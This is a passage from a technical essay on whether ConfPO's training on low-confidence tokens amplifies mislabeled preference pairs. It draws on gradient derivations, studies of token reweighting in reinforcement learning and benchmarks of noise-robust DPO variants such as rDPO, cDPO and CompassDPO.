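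Differences between responses don't cancel in this way. Take a second response of 100 tokens, 90 with probability 0.97 and 10 with probability 0.10. Its total is 0.117 under SimPO, about 40% of the first response's total, and 0.90 under ConfPO, almost 30% more than the first's. By this arithmetic, ConfPO shifts influence towards responses that are predictable except in a few places. If wrong labels are more common on such responses, no choice of β or learning rate will correct for it. Nobody seems to have checked whether they are.

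These totals ignore direction. Gradients are vectors, so two large ones can cancel while many small ones add up. If all 100 gradients in the first response pointed in unrelated directions, the 60 predictable tokens would contribute less than 1% of the squared length of their sum. But if those 60 all pointed the same way and the other 40 pointed in unrelated directions, the combined gradient would have a length of 3 for the predictable tokens and 4.4 for the rest. Leaving out the predictable tokens would then substantially change the direction of the update.

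### Which tokens move the model in reinforcement learning

The best evidence on how these gradients interact comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a way of training models on mathematics and logic. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one against the known solution. GRPO, the most common algorithm, gives each answer an advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens in the better answers and lowers it in the worse ones, much as DPO does with chosen and rejected responses. The same factor of 1 − p sets the size of each token's gradient.

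Yang and colleagues tested a Qwen model partway through GRPO training on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles. They sorted the tokens into four groups by probability and updated the model on one group at a time. Updating on only the tokens with probability below 0.25 changed token probabilities in almost the same pattern as updating on all of them. It even changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than training on those tokens alone did.

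The probabilities of predictable tokens often moved in the wrong direction. In a normal GRPO step, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with probability above 0.75 in the better answers became more probable, although the training signal was to raise all of them. This shows that spillover from improbable tokens can outweigh the small gradients of predictable ones.

### Less weight or more?

If improbable tokens dominate the update, giving them less weight might help. Yang and colleagues tried multiplying each token's advantage by αp + (1 − α). With α = 0.3, a token with probability p = 0.05 keeps 72% of its weight, and one with p = 0.95 keeps almost all of it. They also tried updating on the improbable tokens first and the others afterwards. On the puzzles, these changes improved a 3-billion-parameter model's score by 36% and 39% relative to plain GRPO. On mathematics, average scores were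 about 39 to 40%, and the gains were only 0.6 to 1.3 points. The mathematics runs all used one random seed.

*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (Le, Ngo Van and colleagues, 2025) similarly gave less weight to tokens with low logits, on the theory that smaller gradients improve generalisation. Its 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.42 to 0.63 on the same kind of puzzles.

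Huang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and restricted which tokens the model could use when generating its training answers. Removing only the least probable tokens, which together made up about 5% of the probability at each position, substantially reduced performance, and stricter limits reduced it further. They then tried giving improbable tokens more weight by multiplying the advantage by 1 + α(1 − p), and compared this with Yang and colleagues' rule on three mathematics competitions.

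| Weighting, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy (%) | At least one of 16 attempts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (DAPO) | 42.1 | 57.9 |
| Less weight on improbable tokens (Yang) | 43.1 | 53.6 |
| More weight on improbable tokens (Huang) | 43.8 | 62.3 |

The two rules reweight tokens in opposite directions, yet both improved average accuracy, which is less surprising given how small the changes were. Without reweighting, the gradient at p = 0.05 is about 19 times the gradient at p = 0.95. With the settings in this comparison, Yang and colleagues' rule lowers that ratio to about 17, and Huang and colleagues' rule raises it to about 22, so improbable tokens still have much larger gradients under both rules.

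The differences in accuracy are also small and uneven. Yang and colleagues' rule gained 6.9 points on the AMC competition and lost 4.6 on AIME 2025. It also ran with a tighter limit on how far each update could raise a token's probability, to keep training stable. Huang and colleagues think the tighter limit partly explains its lower score over 16 attempts. I would trust the ranking on that measure more if both rules had used the same limit.

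### Useful tokens and accidents

Huang and colleagues' restriction experiment removed improbable tokens from the answers, whereas Yang and colleagues kept them and changed only how much they counted. A model that can never write an unlikely token can't learn that an unlikely first step solves the problem. Huang and colleagues' result therefore shows that such tokens are worth having, but it is weaker evidence about how large their gradients should be.

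Other improbable tokens are accidents. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu et al., 2026) shows a model's answer to a geometry problem that lapses into corrupted symbols, Korean words and irrelevant remarks before it starts again and solves the problem. The final answer was correct, so GRPO rewarded those tokens along with the solution. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to mark local errors in rewarded answers during the first 50 updates of a small Qwen model, and it marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint.

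Their remedy, TACO, reduces the reward for a token only if it is improbable by the standards of its position. The test compares the token's surprisal, −log p, with the average surprisal H that the model expects there. With the default setting, TACO reduces a token's weight if

p < 0.01 × e^(−H)

When the model is almost certain what comes next, the entropy H is near zero and the limit is close to 0.01. When many continuations are plausible, the limit is much lower, so an unusual but reasonable token keeps its full weight. A flagged token keeps at least a tenth of its weight. TACO does not change the penalties in wrong answers.

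Across four models and eight benchmarks, with three runs each, TACO raised the average score by 2.2 to 3.2 points over GRPO. Lou and colleagues tested Yang and colleagues' reweighting on three of those models, where it gained 0.2 to 1.1 points. On the smallest model, selecting tokens by probability alone, without H, lowered the score by 1.9 points relative to full TACO. Removing the flagged tokens' reward entirely lowered it by 2.6 points, so some of those tokens were evidently worth learning from.

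ConfPO defines low-confidence tokens far more broadly than TACO does. In the 100-token example, it selects tokens with a probability of 0.30, which TACO would never affect. This broader group will contain both important choices and accidents, and the factor 1 − p gives both large gradients. Improbable tokens can therefore be essential and also dominate the gradient, and trimming the most implausible ones can still help.

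It also matters whether training raises or lowers an improbable token. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) derives how one small step on a token changes the rest of the distribution. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and training raises one of the two improbable ones. Each competitor's logit falls in proportion to its probability, so the step mainly lowers the logit of the 0.90 token. The other improbable token therefore also gains probability, by about 40% as much, even though nothing in the training data supported it. Lowering an improbable token has the opposite effect and concentrates probability on the 0.90 token.

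Experiments that trained a 3-billion-parameter model on selected groups of tokens confirmed this. A token counted as improbable if its probability was below the sum of the squared probabilities at its position, which is 0.815 in the example. When training only raised the probabilities of improbable tokens in the better answers, the model's text became increasingly random. When training only lowered the probabilities of improbable tokens in the worse answers, results improved at first, but then the model collapsed into confident repetition.

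Doing both at once most closely matches ConfPO, which raises the probability of unlikely tokens in one response and lowers it in the other. Combining the two was more stable than doing either alone, but did worse than training on every token of the better answers. Yang and colleagues likewise found that leaving out high-probability tokens made GRPO significantly worse. ConfPO's gain from leaving them out of preference pairs may therefore depend on its data or loss, and may not apply to unlikely tokens in general.

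### Checked answers and preference labels

None of these experiments used deliberately wrong rewards. A program that checks a final number against the known solution will seldom accept a wrong answer, so the errors that Lou and colleagues found were a few bad tokens inside correctly rewarded answers. TACO wouldn't fix a flipped preference label, because it treats a rewarded answer as good overall and searches it for parts that don't belong.

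Reinforcement learning also gives errors more chances to average out. Yang and colleagues sampled 8 answers per problem and Huang and colleagues sampled 16, with new answers at every step. If a meaningless token appears about equally often in right and wrong answers, its rewards and penalties roughly cancel. In ConfPO's experiments, the model trained on each preference pair once, with one label. Other pairs might counteract a wrong label, but only if they involve similar text.

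Finally, low-probability tokens can arise for different reasons in the two settings. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, so it samples a token with a probability of 0.01 about once in a hundred draws. In ConfPO's Base setup, other models wrote the responses, and a token may be improbable because the policy would have used different phrasing. Such tokens can recur throughout a response, and their large gradients will pull the policy towards that phrasing or away from it, depending on whether the response is labelled preferred or rejected.

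## What a wrong label does to the selected tokens

In the sorting example from Yoon and colleagues, one response correctly answers 99 and the other answers 1. Suppose the labeller mistakenly marks the response ending in 1 as chosen. ConfPO still selects the same tokens, because selection doesn't depend on the label, but training now moves their probabilities in the opposite direction. It raises the probability of the wrong answer, 1, and lowers the probability of the low-confidence tokens in the correctly sorted response.

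Raising the logit of that final 1 also lowers the logits of competing tokens, including the right answer's. If the policy gave the 1 a probability of 0.05 and the first 9 of 99 a probability of 0.60, a step that raised the 1's logit by 0.95 would lower the 9's by 0.60. SimPO would push these tokens in the same wrong direction, so ConfPO amplifies the wrong label only if leaving out the predictable tokens around them does more damage.

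### Two senses of amplification

"More damage" can mean absolute or relative amplification. Absolute amplification means that flipped labels cause larger parameter updates than they would if training used every token. Relative amplification means that flipped labels gain influence compared with correct ones. If selection doubled the update from every pair, the amplification would be only absolute, and a lower learning rate could undo it. Changing the learning rate would not help if selection doubled only the updates from flipped pairs, because the learning rate scales the updates from all pairs equally.

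*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proposes a loss for noisy labels called rDPO, which adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight DPO gives each pair, where ε is the noise rate. At a noise rate of 20%, that adds 0.33. If the policy already ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 2, a correct label's weight rises from 0.12 to 0.45, and a flipped label's rises from 0.88 to 1.21. The flipped label therefore causes a larger wrong update than in DPO, but its weight is 2.7 times that of a correct label instead of 7.4 times.

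Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training a small model to complete film reviews with positive sentiment, with 40% of the preference labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO, and 0.83 for cDPO, which subtracts ε from DPO's factor and so makes the wrong updates smaller. Larger wrong updates therefore don't necessarily make a method less robust, and the more serious worry is a method that enlarges wrong updates relative to correct ones.

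A drop in scores after flipping some labels doesn't establish either kind. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) swapped the responses in 10% of the training pairs for their method, TBPO, which compares the two responses token by token. Its average over six benchmarks fell from 70.4 to 67.5 in one version and from 70.5 to 67.6 in the other. But DPO and the other baselines have the same scores in the clean and noisy comparisons, so those scores evidently come from clean training, and DPO might have lost more or less than TBPO with noisy labels. The comparison also leaves out ConfPO.

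### The argument in five premises

The case that ConfPO amplifies wrong labels runs as follows:

1. ConfPO trains only on tokens whose probability is at or below the average for their response.
2. These tokens tend to have larger gradients than the ones it leaves out.
3. A flipped label reverses the direction of the update on every selected token.
4. A flipped pair therefore moves the parameters further than it would if training used every token.
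5. Selection enlarges the updates from flipped pairs more than those from correctly labelled pairs.

The first premise is true by definition. Published measurements and the softmax formula support the second, and the third follows from the loss, as shown below. The fourth amounts to absolute amplification and the fifth to relative amplification, and neither follows automatically from the premises before it.

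### What a flip does to the update

Let m be the true-order margin, meaning the policy's implicit reward for the truly better response minus that for the worse one. In ConfPO,

m = (β/n_b) Σ_t s_t log p_t − (β/n_w) Σ_t s_t log p_t

The first sum is over the better response and the second is over the worse one, which have n_b and n_w selected tokens, respectively. Let G be the gradient of m. A step along G raises the probability of the selected tokens in the better response and lowers it for those in the worse response.

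With a correct label, the loss is −log σ(m − γ). With a flipped label, it is −log σ(−m − γ). Gradient descent therefore moves the parameters in proportion to

correct label: +σ(γ − m) · G

flipped label: −σ(γ + m) · G

The mask affects both updates only through m and G. It doesn't depend on which response is labeled chosen, so m and G are the same under either label. Flipping the label therefore reverses the direction of the update over the same tokens.

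Subtracting one update from the other shows how much difference a flip makes:

[ σ(γ − m) + σ(γ + m) ] · G

DPO has no target margin, so γ is zero and the bracket always equals 1. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) bases a defence on this property. It studies log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a linear function of the parameters apart from a normalising term. G is then constant, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same amount throughout training. In a neural network, G changes as the model learns, so the shift changes too.

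With a target margin of 2, the bracket is 1.76 at m = 0 and falls towards 1 as the margin grows in either direction. So at a given margin and γ, selection changes the effect of a flip only by changing G. In ConfPO's main version, dividing by the number of selected tokens tends to make G longer. At the same β and ignoring direction, the gradient total grew by a factor of about 2.3 for the first 100-token response in the previous section and about 7.7 for the second. Selection is therefore likely to amplify a flip's effect in absolute terms before any adjustment, but a smaller β and an optimiser such as Adam can offset some of the increase.

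The DPO version has no such division. Selection only removes some of the terms in G, which usually makes G shorter. G can become longer only if the gradients of the predictable tokens were cancelling part of the rest. Absolute amplification therefore depends as much on how ConfPO scales the loss as on which tokens it keeps.

### The expected update under random flips

Now suppose each label flips with probability ε, regardless of what the pair contains. Weighting the two updates by how often they occur gives the expected update:

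[ (1 − ε) σ(γ − m) − ε σ(γ + m) ] · G

The bracket is the net weight. When m = 0, the two sigmoids are equal and the net weight is (1 − 2ε)σ(γ). At a noise rate of 20%, flipped labels cancel 40% of the update that clean labels would give. This fraction is the same for every mask, so although SimPO and ConfPO have different gradients G, selection alone causes no relative amplification when m = 0.

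Flips also add scatter to the updates, but at m = 0 selecting tokens doesn't change the size of that scatter relative to the average update. Each label multiplies the update by +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is flipped. With 20% of labels flipped at random, that sign has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A longer G increases the average update and its scatter by the same factor. If 100 pairs shared the same G, the average would be 7.5 standard errors from zero, whether G came from all the tokens or a selection.

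Published papers already contain parts of this calculation. For γ = 0, the net weight simplifies to σ(−m) − ε, the factor Chowdhury and colleagues derive for cDPO. Zhu and colleagues write the bias from flipped labels as the expected difference between the gradients of the flipped and correct pair. Neither derivation includes a mask or a target margin. Yoon and colleagues don't give the extension to ConfPO, but it follows directly from the ConfPO loss.

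### How the balance changes during training

As the policy learns to rank pairs correctly, correct labels get less weight and flipped labels get more. The table shows the net weight at a noise rate of 20%.

| True-order margin m | Net weight, γ = 0 | Net weight, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| 2 | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −0.18 | −0.10 |

For γ = 0, the net weight reaches zero at a margin of m = ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at 20% noise. For γ = 2, it reaches zero near 3.1. Raising the noise to 40% lowers these margins to 0.41 and 1.40, respectively. Above them, the flipped labels together outweigh the more common correct ones, so the expected update shrinks the margin.

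Zhu and colleagues found the same turning point for DPO by studying when it helps to give noisy pairs less weight. At the start of training, down-weighting them doesn't help at any noise rate below 50%, because it removes more correct signal than noise. Later, when the model separates most pairs by a good margin, flipped labels increasingly dominate the gradient. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) reaches a related result with influence functions, which estimate how far the trained parameters would move if a few flipped pairs were added to the data. As the policy's margin against a flipped label grows, DPO's factor for that pair approaches 1, so DPO never reduces that pair's weight.

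What happens at the turning point depends on how much the pairs have in common. If many pairs involve the same choice, a single change in the parameters moves all their margins together, and the margins settle near the turning point, which is the best fit to the noisy labels. But a large model can also fit a pair through details that no other pair shares. The correct pairs then no longer counteract the flipped ones, and the model memorises the wrong labels as training continues. This is ordinary overfitting, and it can occur with or without token selection.

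A larger γ delays the turning point, and ConfPO generally uses a higher γ and a lower β than SimPO. With Yoon and colleagues' settings for Llama-3-Base (β = 1.0 and γ = 2.0), a margin of 3.1 would require the geometric mean probability of the selected tokens to be 22 times as high in the better response as in the worse one. That is a large difference to produce in one epoch, although some pairs may start with part of it.

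### Selection also changes the margin

So far the comparison has assumed that SimPO and ConfPO have the same margin on a pair. Unlike DPO's margins, which all start at zero, theirs can start at any value, and the policy can even favour one response under SimPO's margin and the other under ConfPO's.

The two 100-token responses from the previous section illustrate this. The "mixed" response has 60 tokens with probability 0.95 and 40 with probability 0.30. The "mostly predictable" response has 90 tokens with probability 0.97 and 10 with probability 0.10. SimPO averages log-probability over all tokens, which gives −0.51 for the mixed response and −0.26 for the mostly predictable one, so the mostly predictable response scores higher. ConfPO averages over only the selected tokens, which gives −1.20 and −2.30, so the mixed response scores higher.

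With β = 1 and γ = 2, if the mixed response is truly better, the margin is −0.25 in SimPO and +1.10 in ConfPO. A flipped label then gets 6% less weight than a correct one in SimPO but 35% more in ConfPO. If the mostly predictable response is better, a flipped label gets 6% more weight in SimPO and 26% less in ConfPO. Selection can therefore make a flipped label more or less influential, depending on the pair. The net effect across a dataset depends on which kind of response tends to be better.

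The margin may also grow faster in ConfPO, because improbable tokens have more room to rise. A token that goes from 0.05 to 0.50 gains 2.3 in log-probability, far more than an already predictable token can gain. If ConfPO's margins do grow faster, the model would reach the turning point sooner, and flipped labels would gain influence earlier than in SimPO. This is conjecture, and ConfPO's lower β and higher γ would delay the turning point. Yoon and colleagues' overoptimization results also show no sign of ConfPO deteriorating sooner than SimPO, at least at the noise level of their data, which is unknown.

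### If flips cluster in certain pairs

In the calculation above, every pair was equally likely to have a flipped label. If flips are instead concentrated in the pairs whose updates grow most under selection, relative amplification can occur even at m = 0.

Suppose half the pairs in a dataset contain two mixed responses and the other half contain two mostly predictable ones. One kind of pair has a noise rate of 10% and the other 30%, so the overall rate is 20%. The table gives the share of the total gradient that comes from flipped pairs. As before, the calculation adds up 1 − p over the tokens, ignores direction and gives every pair the same factor.

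| Where flips are more common | SimPO | ConfPO | DPO | ConfPO's DPO version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly predictable pairs | 15.5% | 21.3% | 15.5% | 14.9% |
| Mixed pairs | 24.5% | 18.8% | 24.5% | 25.1% |

If flipped labels were spread evenly across pairs, every entry would be 20%. If they cluster in the mostly predictable pairs, ConfPO raises their share from 15.5% to 21.3%, which is relative amplification. If they cluster in pairs with many low-confidence tokens, ConfPO lowers their share. Its DPO version doesn't divide by the number of selected tokens, so it has the opposite effect, though a very small one. The intuitive worry that flips do more harm in pairs with many low-confidence tokens therefore fits the DPO version better than ConfPO's main version.

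Some evidence suggests that wrong labels cluster in pairs whose responses the policy barely separates. Zhu and colleagues took 128 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues and measured how differently a small Qwen model ranked the tokens of the two responses before any preference training. They then split the pairs at the median score. A reward model's preferences matched the dataset's labels for 82.8% of the pairs above the median, but only 59.4% of those below it. If the reward model is usually right, labels are less reliable when the policy's token probabilities differ little between the two responses. However, the sample may be unusual. The score subtracts the rejected response's average rank from the chosen response's, so some values should be negative, but the reported ranges contain none.

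Training results are consistent with this. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), four models did better when trained without difficult pairs (those with a high validation loss). The improvement was larger on UltraFeedback Binarized, which contains known labelling errors, than on a cleaner dataset. This is relevant to ConfPO's Base models, which also trained on UltraFeedback.

But a pair can be difficult without being mislabeled. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained models on separate samples of 5,000 pairs, sorted by the gap between the responses' scores. The pairs with small gaps produced worse models under ordinary DPO, but the paper argues that they contain useful information if training handles them differently.

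These studies measured how hard it is to tell two responses apart. They didn't count low-confidence tokens or compare probabilities within each response, so they don't show whether wrong labels cluster in the pairs that ConfPO favours.

### Errors inside correctly labelled responses

Training can also raise the probability of a wrong token when the label is right. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, gives an example in which GPT-4o solves a mathematics problem. The researchers estimated the chance of a correct final answer after each token by sampling 529 completions from that point. One token, "negative", had a probability of 0.31 and greatly increased the chance of a correct answer. A later token, with a probability of 0.12, lowered that chance again.

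The solution was correct, so a preference dataset would list it as chosen. DPO would then strongly push up the risky token's probability because it was low. ConfPO would very probably select this token too, but it would also select "negative", the token that rescued the solution. Many other tokens had probabilities well below 0.31 but didn't change the chance of success much. So a token's probability alone isn't enough to tell a lucky choice from a dangerous one.

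Selection can amplify these local errors in a way similar to how it amplifies flipped labels. It gives errors more influence if they make up a larger share of the selected tokens than of the rest, and less if they make up a smaller share. A false statement to which the policy assigns low probability would probably stay in the mask. A common misconception, which the policy may predict with confidence, would probably drop out, so ConfPO wouldn't reinforce it directly.

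Responses with uneven quality may also be harder to label. *TIS-DPO* (2024), which presents another token-level method, includes a theorem that links larger differences in reward among a response's tokens to a higher chance of a wrong label. Low-confidence tokens might mark the places where quality varies, which would connect local errors to flipped labels, but this is conjecture because a token's probability is not its reward.

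### Rare tokens and errors that don't average out

When many pairs train the model on the same choice, the correct labels usually outnumber the wrong ones. At a noise rate of 20%, a single pair pushes the model in the wrong direction 20% of the time. With three pairs, the majority of labels is wrong 10% of the time, falling to 6% with five and 2% with nine.

Low-confidence tokens include names, numbers and unusual phrases that may occur in just one pair. Predictable tokens are more often common words in familiar constructions, which recur across the dataset. Leaving out the predictable tokens could therefore remove the part of the update where label errors average out best and keep the part where they persist. Im and Li prove that a simplified preference model can stay accurate at noise rates approaching 50%, but only with well-separated data and enough samples, and rare tokens have few samples.

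Research on image classifiers and other networks offers some support for this mechanism. A survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), describes how the gradients of wrongly labelled examples tend to point in inconsistent directions and cancel early in training, while correctly labelled examples reinforce one another. *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) found that the gradients of correctly labelled examples dominate at first and those of wrongly labelled ones dominate later. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), a linear model trained with 40% flipped labels also learned the true labels first and then memorised the false ones, so this order doesn't require a deep network.

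However, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic with some wrong answers and found that, from the first epochs, they memorised the wrong answers faster than they learned the right ones. The paper attributes this to larger updates from the wrongly labelled examples. It used full-batch training, where every step uses the whole dataset. Preference training normally uses small batches, so it may not behave the same way.

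DPO itself seems slow to memorise labels that contradict the model's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) trained GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models on Anthropic's dialogues and found that, before overfitting began, DPO rarely changed which response a model ranked higher. For Pythia-2.8B, it reversed fewer than 10% of the rankings that initially contradicted the label. DPO reduced its loss mostly by widening margins on pairs that the model already ranked as labelled. If a pair that the policy ranks correctly has a flipped label, the policy would therefore usually not fit that label after one epoch, although the label would still affect the parameters.

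That result makes large-scale memorisation unlikely in a short DPO run, but it may not apply to ConfPO, because a margin computed on a few improbable tokens may be easier to reverse than one computed on the whole response. It is also unclear how much difference token selection would make, since rare, improbable tokens already account for most of the gradient in SimPO. Leaving out the predictable tokens matters only if their small gradients add up across many pairs.

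### Correct labels use the same tokens

Low-confidence tokens may also carry most of the useful information about preference, in which case selecting them would help even with noisy labels. Suppose, for illustration, that selection doubles the useful part of each update, and set SimPO's useful part on clean data to 1. With 20% random flips and margins near zero, the expected useful part would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for SimPO and twice that, 1.2, for ConfPO. ConfPO could therefore make larger mistakes on flipped pairs and still learn more overall.

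Yoon and colleagues' experiments give this argument some support, since selecting low-confidence tokens worked better than using all tokens or a random selection. Studies of which tokens have low probabilities support it less. *ProFit* (2026), a paper on supervised fine-tuning, divided tokens into "core" and "trivial" ones and measured their probabilities with Qwen3-4B-Base. Core tokens clustered at high probabilities, and most low-probability tokens were trivial. Le and colleagues found a similar pattern among frequent tokens in mathematical reasoning. Those with the highest average probabilities were mostly operators, brackets and variable names, where a small error can ruin a solution, while those with the lowest were mostly generic words.

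In an example from another reinforcement learning study, *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the low-probability tokens included both words that can redirect a line of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Then", and words the researchers considered mostly irrelevant, such as "We", "also" and "that".

If most selected tokens are trivial, a flipped label will mainly change the model's phrasing and have little effect on its factual accuracy or reasoning, but a correct label will also do little to improve them. Phrasing can matter in preference data, though, because one response may have won for its tone or brevity. Classifications based on mathematics or reference answers can easily miss this, so they don't establish how much preference information the selected tokens contain.

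## How much wrong labels harm direct alignment

Flipped labels do some damage even when training uses every token. Several teams have measured this by flipping a known share of the labels in a preference dataset, training a model on it and testing the model. With 30 to 40% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell by between 2 and more than 20 points.

### Random flips on whole responses

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a safety dataset with about 26,900 training pairs. They randomly flipped 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the training labels and left the test data unchanged. They measured win rate through pairwise comparisons by GPT-4.1 mini and counted unsafe responses with a classifier called MD-Judge. Each arrow in the table goes from the result with no added flips to the result with 30% flipped. IPO is a variant of DPO with a squared loss, and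 the other methods are corrections explained below.

| Method | Win rate (%) | Unsafe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia before training | 40.2 | 73.3 |
| DPO | 44.2 → 41.8 | 57.1 → 69.1 |
| IPO | 45.3 → 42.2 | 61.7 → 68.8 |
| cDPO | 45.3 → 42.7 | 60.3 → 71.3 |
| rDPO | 46.5 → 43.0 | 57.8 → 65.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 → 52.9 | 17.0 → 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 → 55.1 | 13.0 → 22.1 |

A drop in win rate can be misleading unless we also know how much the training achieved with the original labels. With those labels, DPO raised Pythia's win rate by only 4 points. Flipping some of those labels reduced that gain by 2.4 points, or about 60%, and removed about three quarters of the improvement in safety. CompassDPO lost 4.8 points but kept about three quarters of a much larger gain.

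DPO also improved Pythia less than any other model. On the same data with no added flips, DPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's win rate from 45% to 74%, so flips could have lowered that model's win rate far more. Small differences in the Pythia results mean little, since DPO's win rate rose slightly, to 45.1%, with 10% of labels flipped.

In 2024, Liang and colleagues ran a broader test with two 7-billion-parameter models and three datasets. GPT-4 judged the models' outputs against those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, for the two dialogue datasets, and against the dataset's own chosen summaries for the Reddit summaries (TL;DR). Here the arrows show the change from no added flips to 40%.

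| Model and dataset | DPO (%) | cDPO (%) | rDPO (%) | ROPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6 → 82.7 | 76.3 → 58.9 | 87.0 → 83.2 | 91.1 → 87.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8 → 65.8 | 65.1 → 62.1 | 68.5 → 66.3 | 75.4 → 74.0 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0 → 49.6 | 59.4 → 49.4 | 62.4 → 52.6 | 79.0 → 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 → 54.0 | 54.0 → 54.2 | 57.8 → 55.9 | 68.9 → 66.7 |
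| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1 → 44.7 | 52.2 → 48.2 | 49.8 → 49.9 | 55.9 → 54.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8 → 35.2 | 52.2 → 43.0 | 54.8 → 46.0 | 78.8 → 79.2 |

DPO loses between 4.0 and 21.6 points. The 7.9-point loss in the first row partly reflects differences between two teams' training runs, because the 90.6% comes from Zephyr-7B-β, a model that another team trained and released.

With 40% of labels flipped, the expected update at zero margin is a fifth of its size with clean labels. Losing 4 to 8 points on the dialogue datasets seems mild by comparison. One reason is that random flips shrink the expected update without reversing it, so a model that sees enough pairs can still learn the right direction. Some of the benefit of preference training may also not depend on correct labels, for instance if the model mostly picks up the style of the dataset. These experiments can't distinguish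 between the two explanations.

### Why the damage varies

Im and Li explain some of the variation theoretically. They represent each prompt by the vector the model computes just before its output layer, and suppose that prompts with opposite correct answers form two clusters on a sphere. Preference training then amounts to finding a boundary between the clusters, and each flipped label pulls that boundary the wrong way. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the boundary can move a lot and still leave nearly every prompt on the correct side.

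In less favourable data, the number of pairs needed to withstand a noise rate of ε grows at least as fast as

1 / ( c² (1 − 2ε)² )

where c measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Going from 20 to 40% flips reduces (1 − 2ε)² from 0.36 to 0.04, so the model needs about nine times as many pairs. Halving c multiplies the number by four.

Im and Li tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of questions from Anthropic's model evaluations. The average vectors of the two groups were 5.1 units apart for questions about a desire to remove safety precautions, and 18.3 units apart for questions about a willingness to make acausal trades. They flipped from 0 to 50% of the labels in steps of 5 percentage points, averaged ten runs per setting, and measured accuracy on held-out preferences. With DPO, IPO and SLiC (a variant with a hinge loss), accuracy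 began to decline at a lower noise rate on the safety questions than on the acausal trade questions.

The separation also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Llama separated both sets of questions more widely and tolerated more flipped labels, while a smaller one separated them less and tolerated fewer. So the damage from wrong labels depends on the model as well as the dataset.

Longer training can increase the harm from wrong labels. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, the Mistral model that Liang and colleagues trained with DPO won 56.8% of comparisons after one epoch and 48.6% after three. This fits the memorisation described in the previous section. ConfPO should be less prone to it because it trains for only one epoch.

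The harm also depends on which pairs are flipped. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* studies an attacker who can flip 30% of the labels in a dataset and chooses which ones. The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences to train a log-linear policy on fixed text features, which is much simpler than a language model. Harm was measured as the policy's KL divergence from one trained on the original labels. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the greatest effect on the gradient, the DPO policy had a divergence of 0.155. Removing the 48,000 pairs with the greatest potential effect before training reduced this to 0.018.

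That defence looks very strong partly because it ranks pairs by the same measure as the attack, so it removes the pairs the attacker chose. It helped much less against an attacker who steered the policy towards a chosen target. In that case, training with a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters gave a divergence of 0.130, and also removing the high-impact pairs lowered it only to 0.118.

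Finally, the wrong labels already present in the "clean" runs make these comparisons understate the damage, and by different amounts for different datasets.

### Corrections that assume a noise rate

The simplest corrections change the loss for every pair in the same way. Write L(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss, where m is now the margin in favour of the response labelled chosen, whether or not that label is right. If the label were reversed, the loss would be L(−m). Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell described in a 2023 note, mixes the two:

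L_cDPO = (1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m)

This softens the label. At ε = 0.2, "chosen" counts as an 80% probability that the response is better, and training stops widening the margin at 1.39, where the policy's preference probability reaches 80%.

Softening labels in cDPO adds to the effect of real flips. Suppose everybody would prefer response A but 20% of labels flip. DPO's target for A is then 80%. If cDPO softens every label by 20%, the target falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the target margin falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The policy still ranks A first, but less strongly. Liang and colleagues note that cDPO's optimum becomes independent of the noise only at ε = 0.5. That setting isn't much use, because the loss is then the same whichever response is labeled "chosen".

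Chowdhury and colleagues' rDPO subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

L_rDPO = [ (1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, this becomes 1.33 L(m) − 0.33 L(−m). To see why it works, take a pair that the policy ranks correctly with a margin of 1. The ordinary loss is L(1) = 0.313 with a correct label and L(−1) = 1.313 with a flipped one. The rDPO losses are:

correct label: 1.33 × 0.313 − 0.33 × 1.313 = −0.02

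flipped label: 1.33 × 1.313 − 0.33 × 0.313 = 1.65

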